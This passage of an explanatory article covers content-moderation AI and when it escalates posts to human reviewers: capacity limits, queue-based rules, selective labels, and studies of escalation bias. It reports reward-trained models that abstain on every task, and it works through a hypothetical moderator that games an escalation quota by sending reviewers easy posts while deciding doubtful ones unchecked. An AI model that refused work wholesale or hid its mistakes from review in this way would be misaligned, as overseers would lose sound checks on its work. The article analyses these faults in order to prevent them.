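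A reward can teach a model to predict how annotators will split on a label. Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, trained a model to match its stated probability to the share of annotators who chose each label, and to explain what people might disagree about. On offensive tweets, the correlation between the model's probabilities and the annotators' shares was 0.61 with an accuracy reward and 0.75 with the full method. This correlation also rises when a model gets more labels right, so it overstates how well the method finds disputed cases.

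Their reward also encourages the model to overstate agreement slightly, because it uses the unsquared gap between the stated probability and the annotators' share. If 70% of people would call a tweet offensive, a panel of five is more likely than not to have at least four votes for "offensive", so the model maximizes its expected reward by stating 80% instead of 70%.

### Why one number can't serve both aims

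Suppose a team wants a single confidence score that finds both likely errors and disputes. It trains the moderator with two equally weighted Brier penalties, one against the reference verdict and one against the share of reviewers who support the moderator's verdict. If the verdict matches the reference with probability p and has the support of an expected share h of reviewers, the total penalty is lowest when the moderator states

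(p + h)/2.

For the comedian's joke, with the majority of 101 reviewers as the reference verdict, p is 0.98 and h is 0.60, so the best stated confidence is 0.79. For the video of a man pouring a clear liquid, suppose "remove" has a 79% chance of being right and all reviewers would agree on the verdict once someone had identified the liquid. Then p and the expected h are both 0.79, and so is the best stated confidence.

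A reviewer may be able to settle the video but not the joke, but a threshold of 0.9 on the combined score sends both to the same queue. Training on the reviewers' share alone wouldn't solve this, because an expected share of 79% could mean a divided panel or a 79% chance of a unanimous one.

In disputes like the joke, more evidence may not help. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* examines posts on the border between hateful and merely offensive. In 73% of the pairs of annotators who chose different labels, both had highlighted largely the same words as their reasons. One model learned to be suitably uncertain about these posts, but it was no more accurate on them.

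A moderation model could instead report two probabilities, although this design is untested. The first is that the post violates the policy, which the platform combines with its losses to calculate decision risk and fill the ordinary review queue. The second is that two reviewers with the same facts would disagree, which determines whether the post goes to the policy team. This second probability is 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48 for the joke and close to 0 for the video. The platform could train the model to estimate it with a Brier penalty on posts that two people have reviewed independently.

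The moderator would still miss some policy gaps even if it used both numbers. Reviewers removed the nicotine-pouch advertisements 97% of the time, so the moderator would put the chance of disagreement at only 6%. It would escalate them only if it noticed that two rules conflict.

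## What an escalation should cost when reviewers are few

The cost threshold assumes that a platform can buy any number of reviews at a fixed price, but reviewers have only so many hours. *Setting Up Content Moderation Teams*, a guide from the Trust & Safety Professional Association, tells platforms to plan for turnaround time, volume, average review time and hours of coverage. Five reviewers with five productive hours each, at five minutes a post, can handle 300 posts a day.

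Suppose a platform receives 10,000 posts a day, an error has a loss of 10, a review has a loss of 1 and reviewers are always right. The moderator therefore escalates whenever its confidence is below 0.90, which happens 800 times a day. Reviewers can handle only 300 posts a day, so the backlog grows by 500. After ten days, 5,000 posts are waiting, and a newly escalated post will wait nearly 17 days for review. By then, almost everyone who was going to see the post has seen it, so the review still has a loss of 1 but prevents almost no harm.

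Each escalation looked worthwhile when the moderator made it. The penalty for escalating is wrong because it accounts for the reviewer's time but not for the benefit of reviewing another post instead.

### Raising the price until 300 posts qualify

Let s be the expected loss that reviewing a post would prevent. With perfect reviewers and no waiting, s is the post's decision risk. The platform wants the 300 reviews that prevent the most. It can find them by adding a charge λ to the ordinary cost of a review, so that a post qualifies only if

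s > c_rev + λ.

At λ = 0, 800 posts qualify. As λ rises, the posts with the smallest savings drop out first, until 300 are left. No other 300 posts would save more, because any swap replaces a post with one that saves less. Economists call λ a shadow price. The full cost of a review is c_rev + λ.

| Review price | Escalate below | Posts per day | Wrong verdicts among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.90 | 800 | 188 |
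| 1.5 | 0.85 | 560 | 158 |
| 2.0 | 0.80 | 420 | 133 |
| 2.5 | 0.75 | 300 | 106 |
| 3.0 | 0.70 | 210 | 82 |

On this platform, the price of an escalation has to rise to 2.5. Reviewers then catch 106 errors a day, compared with about 70 if they reviewed 300 posts picked at random from the original 800. The other 500 posts keep the moderator's verdict, and about 80 of those verdicts are wrong. One more review would go to a post with nearly a 25% chance of error, so it would save almost 2.5 at a cost of 1. The platform should therefore hire more reviewers.

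When the losses are unequal, a reviewer shortage doesn't affect all posts equally. With the earlier losses of 5 for a missed violation and 1 for a wrongful removal, an escalation penalty of 0.5 sends posts with a violation probability between 10% and 50% to reviewers. A penalty of 0.7 narrows that range to between 14% and 30%. As a result, a few more doubtful posts stay up, but many more are removed without human review.

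When review times vary, the penalty for escalating should be proportional to the minutes a review takes. To be worthwhile, escalating a video that takes ten minutes to review then has to prevent twice as much loss as escalating a text that takes five.

### Getting today's price to a trained moderator

With L = 4 and r = 0.5, the three-way reward trains the model to escalate when its confidence is below 0.90. Lowering that threshold to 0.75 would require r = −0.25. A reward fixed in training also can't adjust to daily changes in staffing and volume. Reviewer capacity can also fall permanently, as it has at Meta.

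One solution is to state the penalty for escalating in the prompt. During training, a program would draw a different penalty for each post and use the same value in the prompt and the reward. A model that is 80% sure would then earn more reward by escalating when the penalty is 1 and more by deciding for itself when it is 2.5. This works only if the model learns to follow the stated penalty.

The alternative is to require a verdict and a confidence on every post and apply the escalation penalty outside the model. A program can move the threshold during the day, or sort the posts and send the top 300 to reviewers. The 500 posts that miss the cut already have a verdict, which is another advantage when reviewers are few. A moderator trained to abstain returns 800 escalations in no particular order, and the 500 that nobody reads have no verdict. Those posts normally stay up unless the platform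 runs the moderator again without the option to escalate.

A team might instead penalise the moderator in training whenever it escalates more than, say, 3% of a batch. Under group relative policy optimisation, lowering the reward of every response equally has no effect, because the method subtracts the group's average reward. The penalty therefore has to fall only on the responses that escalate, which makes it a penalty for each escalation that applies only when the batch exceeds its limit.

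That penalty is set for the training posts, which may be much harder than live traffic. Suppose the 800 doubtful posts are 8% of traffic, but the team has selected training posts so that 40% are doubtful. A 3% limit then teaches the moderator to escalate only the hardest 7.5% of doubtful posts, so reviewers who could read 300 posts a day receive 60. The measured escalation rate is also noisy in small batches. At a true rate of 3%, a batch of 64 posts should contain about two escalations, but about one batch in seven will contain none. And on a day with 20,000 posts, a moderator that has learned the 3% rate perfectly escalates 600, twice as many as the reviewers can read. A batch penalty may help prevent excessive escalation during training, but it can't match escalations to the number of reviewers at work.

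### Measuring the model and its reviewers together

An early study of moderation under a capacity limit came from Google and its unit Jigsaw. Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, let reviewers read only a fixed share α of comments and measured the accuracy of the whole system. They define review efficiency as the share of reviewed comments on which the model would have been wrong. If reviewers are always right, the accuracy of the model and reviewers together is

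model's accuracy + α × review efficiency.

On the platform above, α is 3% and review efficiency is 106/300, or 35%, so reviews raise accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points.

High accuracy means little when violations are rare. The ordinary version of the researchers' model was 96.3% accurate on comments from news sites, but labeling every comment harmless would have been 97.5% accurate. The researchers therefore preferred an AUROC computed after reviewers had corrected their share of comments.

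The model was BERT, a small language model from 2018, trained on Wikipedia discussion pages. Kivlichan and colleagues tested it on more Wikipedia comments and on comments from about 50 news sites, the collection Yadav later audited. They compared five ways to estimate uncertainty: the model's plain probability, the average of ten runs with random parts of the network switched off, the average of ten separately trained models, a network modified to give better uncertainty estimates, and an ensemble of these modified networks.

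Choosing which comments to send to reviewers mattered more than choosing the method. On Wikipedia comments, sending the most uncertain ones instead of the most toxic-looking ones improved the combined AUROC more than any change of model did. The researchers report gains of more than 30 percentage points in review efficiency and about 0.01 in combined AUROC. Before any review, all five methods with standard training had an AUROC of about 0.97 on Wikipedia comments and 0.77 to 0.78 on news comments, so none worked well on unfamiliar text.

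Sending the most toxic-looking comments did find more errors once reviewers could read a large share, because the models wrongly flagged harmless comments more often than they missed toxic ones. This strategy also suits a platform that removes nothing without a reviewer's approval, because the only automatic decision there is to keep a post, and so decision risk rises steadily with the probability of violation.

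Kivlichan and colleagues found that the Brier score, which Shaikh recommends for judging a model, is a poor guide to how well the model works with reviewers. Focal loss, a training method that gives more weight to hard examples, worsened the ordinary model's Brier score on news comments from 0.025 to 0.038, but models trained this way tended to have a higher combined AUROC. When review capacity is fixed, a platform needs to know which posts to review first, and probabilities that are all somewhat off can still put posts in a useful order. When losses are unequal, the order itself depends on calibration, but Kivlichan and colleagues didn't study that case.

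The study assumes that reviewers never err and that all the comments are available at once, so no comment ever waits.

### Letting the queue set the price

Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, also account for the time posts wait for review. In their model, posts arrive one at a time and the system makes three decisions. First, it classifies each post, immediately keeping or removing it according to whether posts of its type, such as those containing a certain word, do more harm than good on average. Second, it decides whether to also admit the post to the review queue. Third, it schedules reviews by choosing which waiting post the next free reviewer reads. The reviewer's decision then replaces the automatic one.

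These decisions have to balance three losses. A post that never gets a review may differ from the average post of its type, so its verdict may be wrong for as long as people view it. A post in the queue may have the wrong verdict until a reviewer reaches it. If the system has too few labels for a type, it may choose the wrong verdict for every post of that type.

When the system already knows the average harm of each type, the admission rule is short. It admits a post if

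β × r × ℓ ≥ Q,

where r is the decision risk per period, ℓ is the number of periods in which people will view the post, Q is the number of similar posts already waiting, and β is a constant. In a system with one queue and a longest viewing life of 10,000 periods, the recommended β is 0.01. Let a wrong verdict have a loss of 1 per period. A long-lived post with a 20% chance of a wrong verdict joins the queue if no more than 20 posts are waiting, and one with a 2% chance joins only if no more than 2 are. If the first post had an audience for only 1,000 periods, its limit would also be 2.

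The queue length therefore serves as λ. When reviewers fall behind, the queue grows and fewer posts qualify for escalation, so nobody has to forecast arrivals or staffing.

Lykouris and Weng compare this rule with an ideal one that knows all arrival rates and staffing in advance and never makes admitted posts wait. With a fixed number of post types, the rule's extra loss per period grows at most with the square root of the longest viewing life, so a hundredfold longer life raises the bound tenfold. They prove that no fixed deterministic policy can guarantee slower growth. Deciding everything automatically, or sending everything to reviewers, can make the extra loss grow in proportion to viewing life. In their example, one post arrives per period and reviewers finish one every two periods on average. Full automation leaves the reviewers idle, while full review makes the queue so long that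 posts expire in it. A fixed threshold can fail in the same way, because it admits either all the posts or none when they are all alike.

The experiments use simulated posts, so they test the rule's logic and not its performance on real comments. In one, an average of 60 posts arrived per 100 periods, while reviewers could handle 45 most of the time and only 10 during regular spells of low capacity. The extra loss of the queue-based rule stayed close to zero. Five rules that ignored the queue did worse, including one that was given the arrival rates and staffing for every period.

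The model assumes that reviewers make no mistakes, that the length of time each post will be viewed is known, and that a post gets the same number of views in every period. If posts get most of their views in the first few hours, waiting would do more harm than the model predicts.

### Posts that never produce a label

A moderator's training labels often come from its own review queue. This creates the problem of selective labels, in which reviewers label only the posts they read, so the moderator learns least about the kinds of posts it never sends them.

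Lykouris and Weng construct an extreme case in which half of the text posts and 95% of the videos are harmful, and videos lose their audience much sooner. The system starts with no labels for videos. It uses a standard remedy for missing data, valuing the review of an unfamiliar post as highly as the evidence allows. Reviewing a text post is still always valued more highly because text posts keep their audience longer. The text queue therefore stays longer, and reviewers always work on the longest queue. With high probability, nobody ever reviews a video, so the system's estimate of the harm in videos stays at zero and it leaves all of them up.

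The proposed solution is a second queue that holds one post at a time, reserved for types of post that the system can't yet classify confidently. Reviewers take that post next, whatever else is waiting. In a simulation of 100,000 periods, reviewers saw no videos without this queue, but with it the system soon learned that the videos were harmful.

Labels also arrive late, and the moderator's escalations lengthen the delay. Lykouris and Weng limit the delay by having reviewers take posts with similar review times in order of arrival. The number of missing labels then can't exceed the length of the queue, which the admission rule keeps short.

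A language model is trained on more information than this simulated system, but it can have the same blind spot. If it is 97% confident that posts with the antisemitic juice-box emoji are harmless, it never escalates them, and no reviewer corrects it. The platform could spend 15 of its 300 daily reviews on a random sample of posts the model decided itself. Reviewers would then catch almost four fewer errors a day among escalated posts, since each of the 15 escalations they give up is about 25% likely to be an error. If 200 juice-box posts arrive daily, the sample would include about nine a month, enough to expose a consistent mistake.

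To estimate the moderator's overall error rate, the team has to weight each randomly sampled post by about 650 and each escalated post by 1. Otherwise the 35% error rate among escalated posts would dominate the estimate.

### What happens while a post waits

A queued post needs a temporary verdict, and the one with the lowest expected loss is the verdict the moderator would have given without a reviewer. With losses of 5 for a missed violation and 1 for a wrongful removal, a post with a 12% probability of violation stays up while it waits. Its decision risk is 0.6, so an immediate review is worthwhile at an escalation penalty of 0.5. If a quarter of the post's views come before the review, the review can reduce the expected loss by only 0.45, so the platform should let the automatic verdict stand.

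Waits grow very quickly as reviewers approach full capacity. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulator that Facebook built to test changes to its review queues. In one example, moving a queue to a team in Texas raised the team's workload from 1,601 to 1,653 hours, out of 1,660 available, and the average time from arrival to decision rose from 189 seconds to 1,343. A platform that sets its penalty for escalation in advance should therefore aim to escalate fewer posts than reviewers can handle, perhaps 285 a day instead of 300. Otherwise a few busy days leave a backlog that quiet days barely reduce.

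The order of the queue matters too. Facebook values a review by the rate of bad experiences it prevents relative to the effort it takes. That value can depend on the post's predicted views, its severity and the review time. The table applies this idea to three invented posts that all stay up while they wait for review.

| Post | Chance of violation | Harm per 1,000 views if violating | Views in the next hour | Review time | Expected harm in the next hour, per minute of review |
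|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | 50% | 1 | 10,000 | 4 minutes | 1.25 |
| Harassment | 30% | 5 | 200 | 1 minute | 0.30 |
| Threat | 10% | 50 | 500 | 1 minute | 2.50 |

The threat goes first, although the moderator is 90% confident that it is harmless. If the insult starts drawing 40,000 views an hour, its value rises to 5 and it moves to the front. This is why Makhijani and colleagues predict views at the time of review rather than when the post arrives.

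Queueing theory has a standard rule of this form, but Makhijani and colleagues explain that Facebook's queues violate its assumptions because arrivals and staffing change during the day, views come in bursts, and a post's severity is unknown until someone reviews it. They therefore simulate a change before making it.

*Bandits for Online Calibration* (2022) describes how Meta ranked posts for human review. The company combined many risk models, some written by hand and some learned, into a single score that gave more weight to the reliable ones. Because trends in violations change which models are reliable, an algorithm kept adjusting the weights. The approach raised Meta's main measure of moderation effectiveness by 13%. Lykouris and Weng point out that its learning method relies on the same optimism about unfamiliar posts that failed in their video example, so it could in principle leave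 some kinds of posts without labels.

Ranking by views can place important cases too low in the queue. A threat sent to one person has only one viewer, so severity has to be able to outweigh reach. Policy gaps can also rank too low. The nicotine-pouch advertisement may have few viewers, but a ruling on it settles every similar advertisement that follows, so its rank should reflect all of them.

### Several reviewers, several prices

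Reviewers differ in language and expertise, so a platform has several capacity limits and needs a price for each. Suppose the moderator's expected loss on a post is 4, and the price of review is 2.5 for a busy specialist and 1 for a generalist. If the post contains coded slang, the specialist errs 5% of the time and the generalist 30%. With a loss of 10 per error, the specialist's review is worth 4 − 0.5 − 2.5 = 1 and the generalist's is worth 4 − 3 − 1 = 0. On an ordinary post with the same expected loss, where the generalist errs 8% of the time, her review is worth 4 − 0.8 − 1 = 2.2, so she should review it and leave the specialist free for posts with coded slang.

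The hard part is learning what each expert is good at. In *When More Experts Hurt*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) show that a classifier trained to choose among several experts tends to learn its own task badly, because it must also learn which expert to trust. Their method picks one confident and correct expert for each training example, which makes the problem close to deferring to a single expert.

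*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) gives each expert a separate workload limit. Its method had lower error costs than the alternatives in most tests, but its advantage over assigning cases at random varied greatly with the costs and the experts' abilities. The method learns those abilities from past data. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) learns them while the system runs and uses a queue to keep each agent within its limit.

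Second opinions are even scarcer. *Venire* (2024), a system for online communities, sends a case to a panel when it predicts that reviewers would disagree. On a dataset of 107,620 comments with five ratings each, its predictions were 73% accurate when it was given the identities of a comment's raters and 70% accurate when it wasn't.

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) also makes the cost of deferring depend on the queue, but it compares its method with the best policy that faces the same queue, which is a more realistic standard than Lykouris and Weng's ideal rule. The comparison counts the costs of both reviewing and waiting. *Learning When to Automate* (Montanari, Scarsini and Perchet, 2026) studies customer service, where a company can spend more on its chatbot to keep requests away from busy staff. Its method, tested only in simulations, weighs that spending against the length of each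 queue. A moderation platform could do something similar when its review price is high, for example by averaging several lines of reasoning on a doubtful post before asking for a reviewer.

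## Over-escalation and under-escalation in practice

Language models differ in how readily they escalate, even before being trained to. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured this in eight models from four families, using records of real human decisions. These covered whether hotel guests cancelled, whether lenders approved loans, which of two films a viewer preferred, and whether crowd workers labelled a Wikipedia comment toxic. The model first predicted the human decision, then chose whether to act on its prediction or escalate to a person.

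Each case included a sentence stating how accurate a simple statistical rule is on cases of that kind. Every model escalated less when the stated accuracy was higher, but at the same stated accuracy some models escalated far more often than others.

### Where models switch from escalating to acting

The researchers fitted a line to each model's results and worked out the accuracy at which the model would escalate half the time.

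| Model | Accuracy at the switching point |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Above 100% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Above 100% |

A figure above 100% means the line predicts mostly escalation even when the model's prediction is certain to be right. Model size doesn't explain the differences. The larger Qwen model is more cautious than the smaller one, but GPT-5-mini is much less cautious than the smaller GPT-5-nano.

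The prompt gave no costs, so no switching point was wrong in itself, but a platform that adopts one of these models also adopts its switching point. If an error costs as much as four reviews, the model should escalate predictions that are less than 75% likely to be right. GPT-5-mini would tend to act on a prediction that is 60% likely to be right, at an expected cost of 1.6 reviews. Llama 3.3 would tend to escalate one that is 95% likely to be right, paying for one review to avoid an expected cost of 0.2 reviews.

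DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then removed the signal and used each model's escalation rate to infer its estimate of its own accuracy. Models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case (66%). GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an inferred estimate of 80% and an actual accuracy of 78%. But its estimate was up to 38 percentage points too low on loans and up to 27 points too high on toxic comments, the only moderation task. A platform that checked only the average would have missed this overconfidence.

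### Stating the costs and reasoning about them

The researchers next tried to move two of the models to the 75% threshold. They told each model that a wrong answer costs four times as much as escalating, let it reason longer, or did both. The table gives the share of decisions that matched the threshold.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Signal only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
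| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Reasoning alone made Qwen's predictions more accurate, but the model also escalated less, so its escalation decisions were no better. Those decisions improved only when Qwen was given the costs and could also reason about them.

In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) told 11 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, that they would lose up to 100 points for a wrong answer, but gave them no estimate of their accuracy. On maths, medical and science questions, the models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% wrong. Under the heavier penalties, they would have scored better by abstaining on every question.

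Mohamadi and colleagues also trained one model with a different penalty stated in each prompt, as a platform might do to tell the model the day's review price. The model abstained only slightly more when the stated penalty was higher, and it did worse than separate models trained for each penalty. A platform whose review price changes daily would therefore do better to keep the threshold outside the model.

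DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fine-tuned a version of Qwen3.5-9B on worked cost calculations. It made almost every decision optimally when the prompt included the accuracy signal. When they removed the signal, a test they ran only on the hotel and loan cases, the share of optimal decisions fell to about 84%. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but it used a made-up accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%.

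Even the 84% figure overstates how well the model judges individual cases, because the test used six cost ratios from 2 to 50. A model that assumes 80% accuracy on every case will always act at ratios of 2 and 4 and always escalate at 8 and above, which is usually the best decision at the extreme ratios. At a ratio of 4, where the best decision depends on the case, only 48% to 68% of decisions were optimal. A moderator trained this way would respond to the price of review, but it would escalate nearly everything or nearly nothing instead of finding the posts that need a person. A platform with a reliable accuracy estimate for each post can apply the threshold itself, without the fine-tuned model.

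### Escalating to avoid penalties

Training with a reward can replace one bad switching point with another. Researchers have found that models can abstain far too much when errors carry heavy penalties, although in puzzles and maths rather than moderation. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on logic puzzles with a three-way reward. With an error penalty of 20, the model ended up abstaining on every puzzle and scoring 0. A model trained with a penalty of 10 averaged 0.56 when scored with the penalty of 20, so abstaining on everything was far from the best response. This result fits the collapse during training that *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* analyses.

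The model trained with a penalty of 10 went through a similar phase. Around step 80 it abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles, but by step 300 it abstained on only 10%. A team that stopped training around step 80 would have had a moderator that escalated almost everything.

Frequent abstention can be worthwhile when wrong answers are heavily penalised. On harder maths problems, a model trained with a penalty of 10 for wrong answers abstained on 34%. It gave about 26 fewer right answers and 9 fewer wrong ones per hundred problems than a model trained without a penalty, so roughly three-quarters of its abstentions gave up a right answer. With the penalty counted, it still scored +35 per hundred problems, while the other model scored −25. Abstention also doesn't have to cause many false refusals, which rose only slightly in the final model of *Abstain-R1*.

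A reward that gives no credit for reaching a verdict can also produce abstention. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained a model on yes-or-no legal questions and rewarded only citations, legal jargon and length. The share of responses with a properly formatted answer fell from 90% to 11%. The researchers can't tell whether the model learned to avoid answering or ran out of room, because its responses grew to fill the 256-token limit and the answer came last. Moderation models that write their reasoning before their verdict could run out of room too. If a platform sends outputs it can't parse to reviewers, it should count them separately from deliberate escalations.

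### Filling a quota with easy posts

No study appears to document a moderator that meets an escalation quota by sending reviewers easy posts, so this risk is an inference from the incentives. A quota alone wouldn't cause this behavior, because a moderator that must escalate some posts does best by escalating those it is most likely to get wrong.

The incentive changes if the platform scores only the posts that reviewers read. Suppose the moderator attaches a provisional verdict to each escalated post. It scores 1 if the reviewer upholds the verdict, −4 if the reviewer overturns it, and 0 for any post that nobody reviews. Escalating an easy post, where the verdict has a 98% chance of being right, scores 0.90 on average, while escalating a doubtful one with a 60% chance scores −1. The moderator therefore scores highest by filling the quota with easy posts and deciding the doubtful ones itself,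 since nobody checks those decisions. This is a form of the selective labels problem in which the moderator has an incentive to choose which posts get labeled. The platform can remove that incentive by also scoring a random sample of the posts the moderator decides itself, weighting each one to represent those not sampled.

### Deciding doubtful posts because reviewers agree

Reviewers uphold most escalated verdicts even when the threshold is right. If a team treated upheld escalations as needless and penalised them, the moderator would learn to decide many doubtful posts itself. Suppose a right verdict earns 1 and a wrong one loses 4, as before, but an escalation earns 1 if the reviewer overturns the provisional verdict and loses 1 if she upholds it. Escalating then has the higher expected reward only when the moderator's confidence is below 0.71, instead of 0.90. This effect is also an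 inference, since no study appears to have tested such a reward.

Researchers have documented that people agree with a model more often after seeing its answer. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 crowd workers label excerpts from community conversations. When people worked alone, their majority labels included 40% of the labels GPT-4 had chosen. When they saw GPT-4's suggestions, that share rose to between 81% and 87%. GPT-4's F1 score was 0.47 when measured against the unassisted labels and 0.79 against the assisted ones, although its own labels hadn't changed.

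In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check emissions figures from company reports, and found that they accepted more wrong suggestions when they had to supply a correction for each error they flagged. A review screen may have the same effect if it takes one click to uphold a verdict but requires a written reason to overturn it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the strength of this automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

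A moderator trained on such reviews would learn to overestimate its accuracy. Suppose it is right on 80% of a set of doubtful posts, and reviewers who see its verdicts approve three in five of its mistakes. The resulting labels agree with the moderator 92% of the time, so with a threshold of 0.90 it learns to decide these posts itself instead of escalating them. With these reviewers, escalating would indeed be worse, because a review costs 1 and prevents an expected loss of only 0.8. If reviewers didn't see the verdict and caught every mistake, each review would prevent an expected loss of 2. The platform should therefore fix the review process before it changes the threshold.

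Hiding the model's verdict may make reviewers less attentive over a long session. *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (Agarwaal, Perla et al., 2026) describes a reviewer who checked 60 AI-generated advertisements twice, two weeks apart. The reviewer marked the product as wrong in 57% of scenes with an AI system's findings on screen, compared with 19% when the findings were hidden. The researchers can't say how many of the extra marks were correct. But in the session without findings, the share of scenes marked wrong fell from 25% over the first 20 advertisements to 12% over the last 20, and the reviewer spent progressively less time on each advertisement. The share showed no such decline in the session with findings. Reviewers who can't see the model's verdict may need shorter sessions that include some posts whose correct label is already known, to check their attention.

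### Uneven escalation across languages and groups

A threshold that suits one language can cause over-escalation in another. In *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions*, Thimma Krishnaram, Hu and Saravanan (2026) compared three versions of the same 3,017 posts: English, Tamil, and the Tamil-English mix that many bilingual people write online. A program generated the Tamil and mixed versions from the English posts. The detector was a small multilingual BERT model trained on English posts, and its thresholds for allowing a post, flagging it or sending it to review were also chosen on English posts.

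| Version | Sent to review | Harmless posts flagged | Hateful posts allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 13.8% | 6.9% | 4.0% |
| Tamil and English mixed | 29.7% | 10.4% | 1.1% |
| Tamil | 63.7% | 6.0% | 0.9% |

Mixing the languages changed the action on more than a quarter of the posts. For example, the system allowed "Pacific Islanders are an indigenous racial group" in English and flagged it in the mixed version. A team that tracked only missed hate speech would conclude that the system worked best in Tamil. People who mix languages would wait for a reviewer about twice as often and have more harmless posts flagged.

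Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues also tried sending a post to review whenever its English and mixed versions led to different actions. This cut false flags on mixed posts from 10.4% to 4.6% but raised the review rate to 35.5%. To use this method, a platform would need a second version of every post. Their detector is much smaller than the language models that now moderate content, so the percentages may not apply to those models, but a team can run the same paired test on any moderator.

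Under-escalation is harder to see because it comes from confident mistakes. *Policy Over Purpose* tested nine moderation systems and general models on 300 slur-containing posts that members of the targeted communities had judged. All of them did worst on language reclaimed within Black communities. Adding definitions of reclaimed use to the prompt changed the models' explanations more than their decisions. The systems couldn't escalate, so the audit doesn't show how many of these posts they would have sent to a person.

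*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested what happens when classifiers abstain on the cases they are least sure about. Average accuracy on the remaining cases rose on all five datasets, but the group with the lowest accuracy gained less than the others or lost accuracy. On one dataset of sentence pairs, when the model decided only the half it was most confident about, the worst group's accuracy rose from 65% to 75%, while the next-worst group's rose from 77% to 95%. On toxic comments, the worst group's accuracy sometimes rose slightly and sometimes fell. The worst groups had unusually many confident errors. When the researchers first trained the models to be similarly accurate on every group, abstaining helped every group.

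Models can also over-escalate posts from groups with little training data. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) notes that models tend to be less certain about under-represented groups, so a confidence threshold sends more of their posts to human reviewers. Requiring the same maximum error rate for every group doesn't remove the difference. As *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) points out, the model then decides fewer cases for groups on which it makes more errors. A platform has to track each group's error rate and its coverage, the share of cases the model decides.

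Differences between groups may also arise because their posts differ. *MIRAGE* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) is designed to isolate the effect of identity by giving a model several versions of a moderation case that differ only in one phrase, such as "Muslim" or "Christian". The model recommends removing, reviewing or keeping the post, and the evidence is ambiguous enough to support either outcome. The paper describes its numerical results as placeholders, so only the design is useful for now.

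A platform that borrows the design could misread its main measure, the average absolute gap between paired decisions, because the gap can be large even when a model ignores religion. A model that chose between keep and remove by coin toss would have an average absolute gap of 50 percentage points. Its signed gap, which Mohammad and Sheikh also propose, would be close to zero. Averages can also hide escalation. If keep counts as 0, review as 0.5 and remove as 1, a group whose posts all go to review gets the same average as a group with half its posts kept and half removed. Comparing the shares of posts kept, reviewed and removed avoids this.

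### An audit of decided and escalated posts

A team can check for over-escalation and under-escalation by drawing random samples of the posts the moderator decided and the posts it escalated. If the moderator escalates without a provisional verdict, the team reruns it on the sampled escalated posts without the option to escalate. Two reviewers then judge each post without seeing the verdict or knowing whether the moderator escalated it, and a third settles any disagreement. The error rate is the share of decided posts with a wrong verdict, and the overturn rate is the share of escalated posts with a wrong provisional verdict.

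The table gives invented results for a platform that weighs one error the same as ten reviews, so a review is worthwhile when the verdict has more than a 10% chance of being wrong. The team sampled 400 posts that the model decided and 200 that it escalated from each area.

| Area | Escalation rate | Wrong among decided | Overturned among escalated | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam, English | 8% | 2 (0.5%) | 8 (4%) | Over-escalation |
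| Hate speech, English | 8% | 6 (1.5%) | 60 (30%) | None visible |
| Hate speech, Tamil and English mixed | 8% | 60 (15%) | 64 (32%) | Under-escalation |
| Harassment, Tamil and English mixed | 8% | 56 (14%) | 10 (5%) | Both |

The escalation rate is the same in every row, so it doesn't show any of these faults. For every thousand spam posts, 80 reviews prevent about three errors, but preventing that many errors justifies only 32 reviews. For mixed-language hate speech, even a randomly chosen post that the moderator decided without escalating would be worth reviewing.

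Combining the four areas would again hide the faults. If they have equal traffic, the overall error rate is 7.75% and the overall overturn rate is 17.75%. The first is below the 10% break-even point and the second is above it, as they should be, so the moderator would appear to be escalating sensibly.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, 2026) point out that withholding answers at random reduces the number of wrong answers without improving any decision. A moderator that escalated posts at random would have an overturn rate equal to its error rate. In the harassment row, the overturn rate is much lower than the error rate, so the moderator is worse than chance at choosing posts for review. A moderator that filled a quota with easy posts would produce the same pattern.

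Zhang and colleagues' results also show why a platform shouldn't take its target from question answering. After training with the 1, 0, −1 reward, their models abstained on questions that the original models had answered wrongly 84% of the time. If a moderator had only two possible verdicts and reviewers overturned 84% of those it escalated, it should reverse those verdicts itself instead of escalating them.

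A moderator can have a low average error rate and still rule on a group of doubtful posts that it should have escalated. If the moderator reports its confidence, the team should sample more posts just above and below the escalation threshold, then weight the results to match ordinary traffic. For example, if 18 of 100 verdicts made with 90% to 92% confidence are wrong, the threshold is too low for that range, even if the overall error rate is 1.5%. Where missed violations do more harm than wrongful removals, the team should also sample kept and removed posts separately.

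Using a single reviewer for each post could hide the over-escalation in spam. If reviewers make mistakes on 8% of posts, independently of the moderator, the measured overturn rate would be about 11% instead of the true 4%, and the reviews would seem worthwhile. Taking the majority of three reviewers would lower the measured rate to about 6%.

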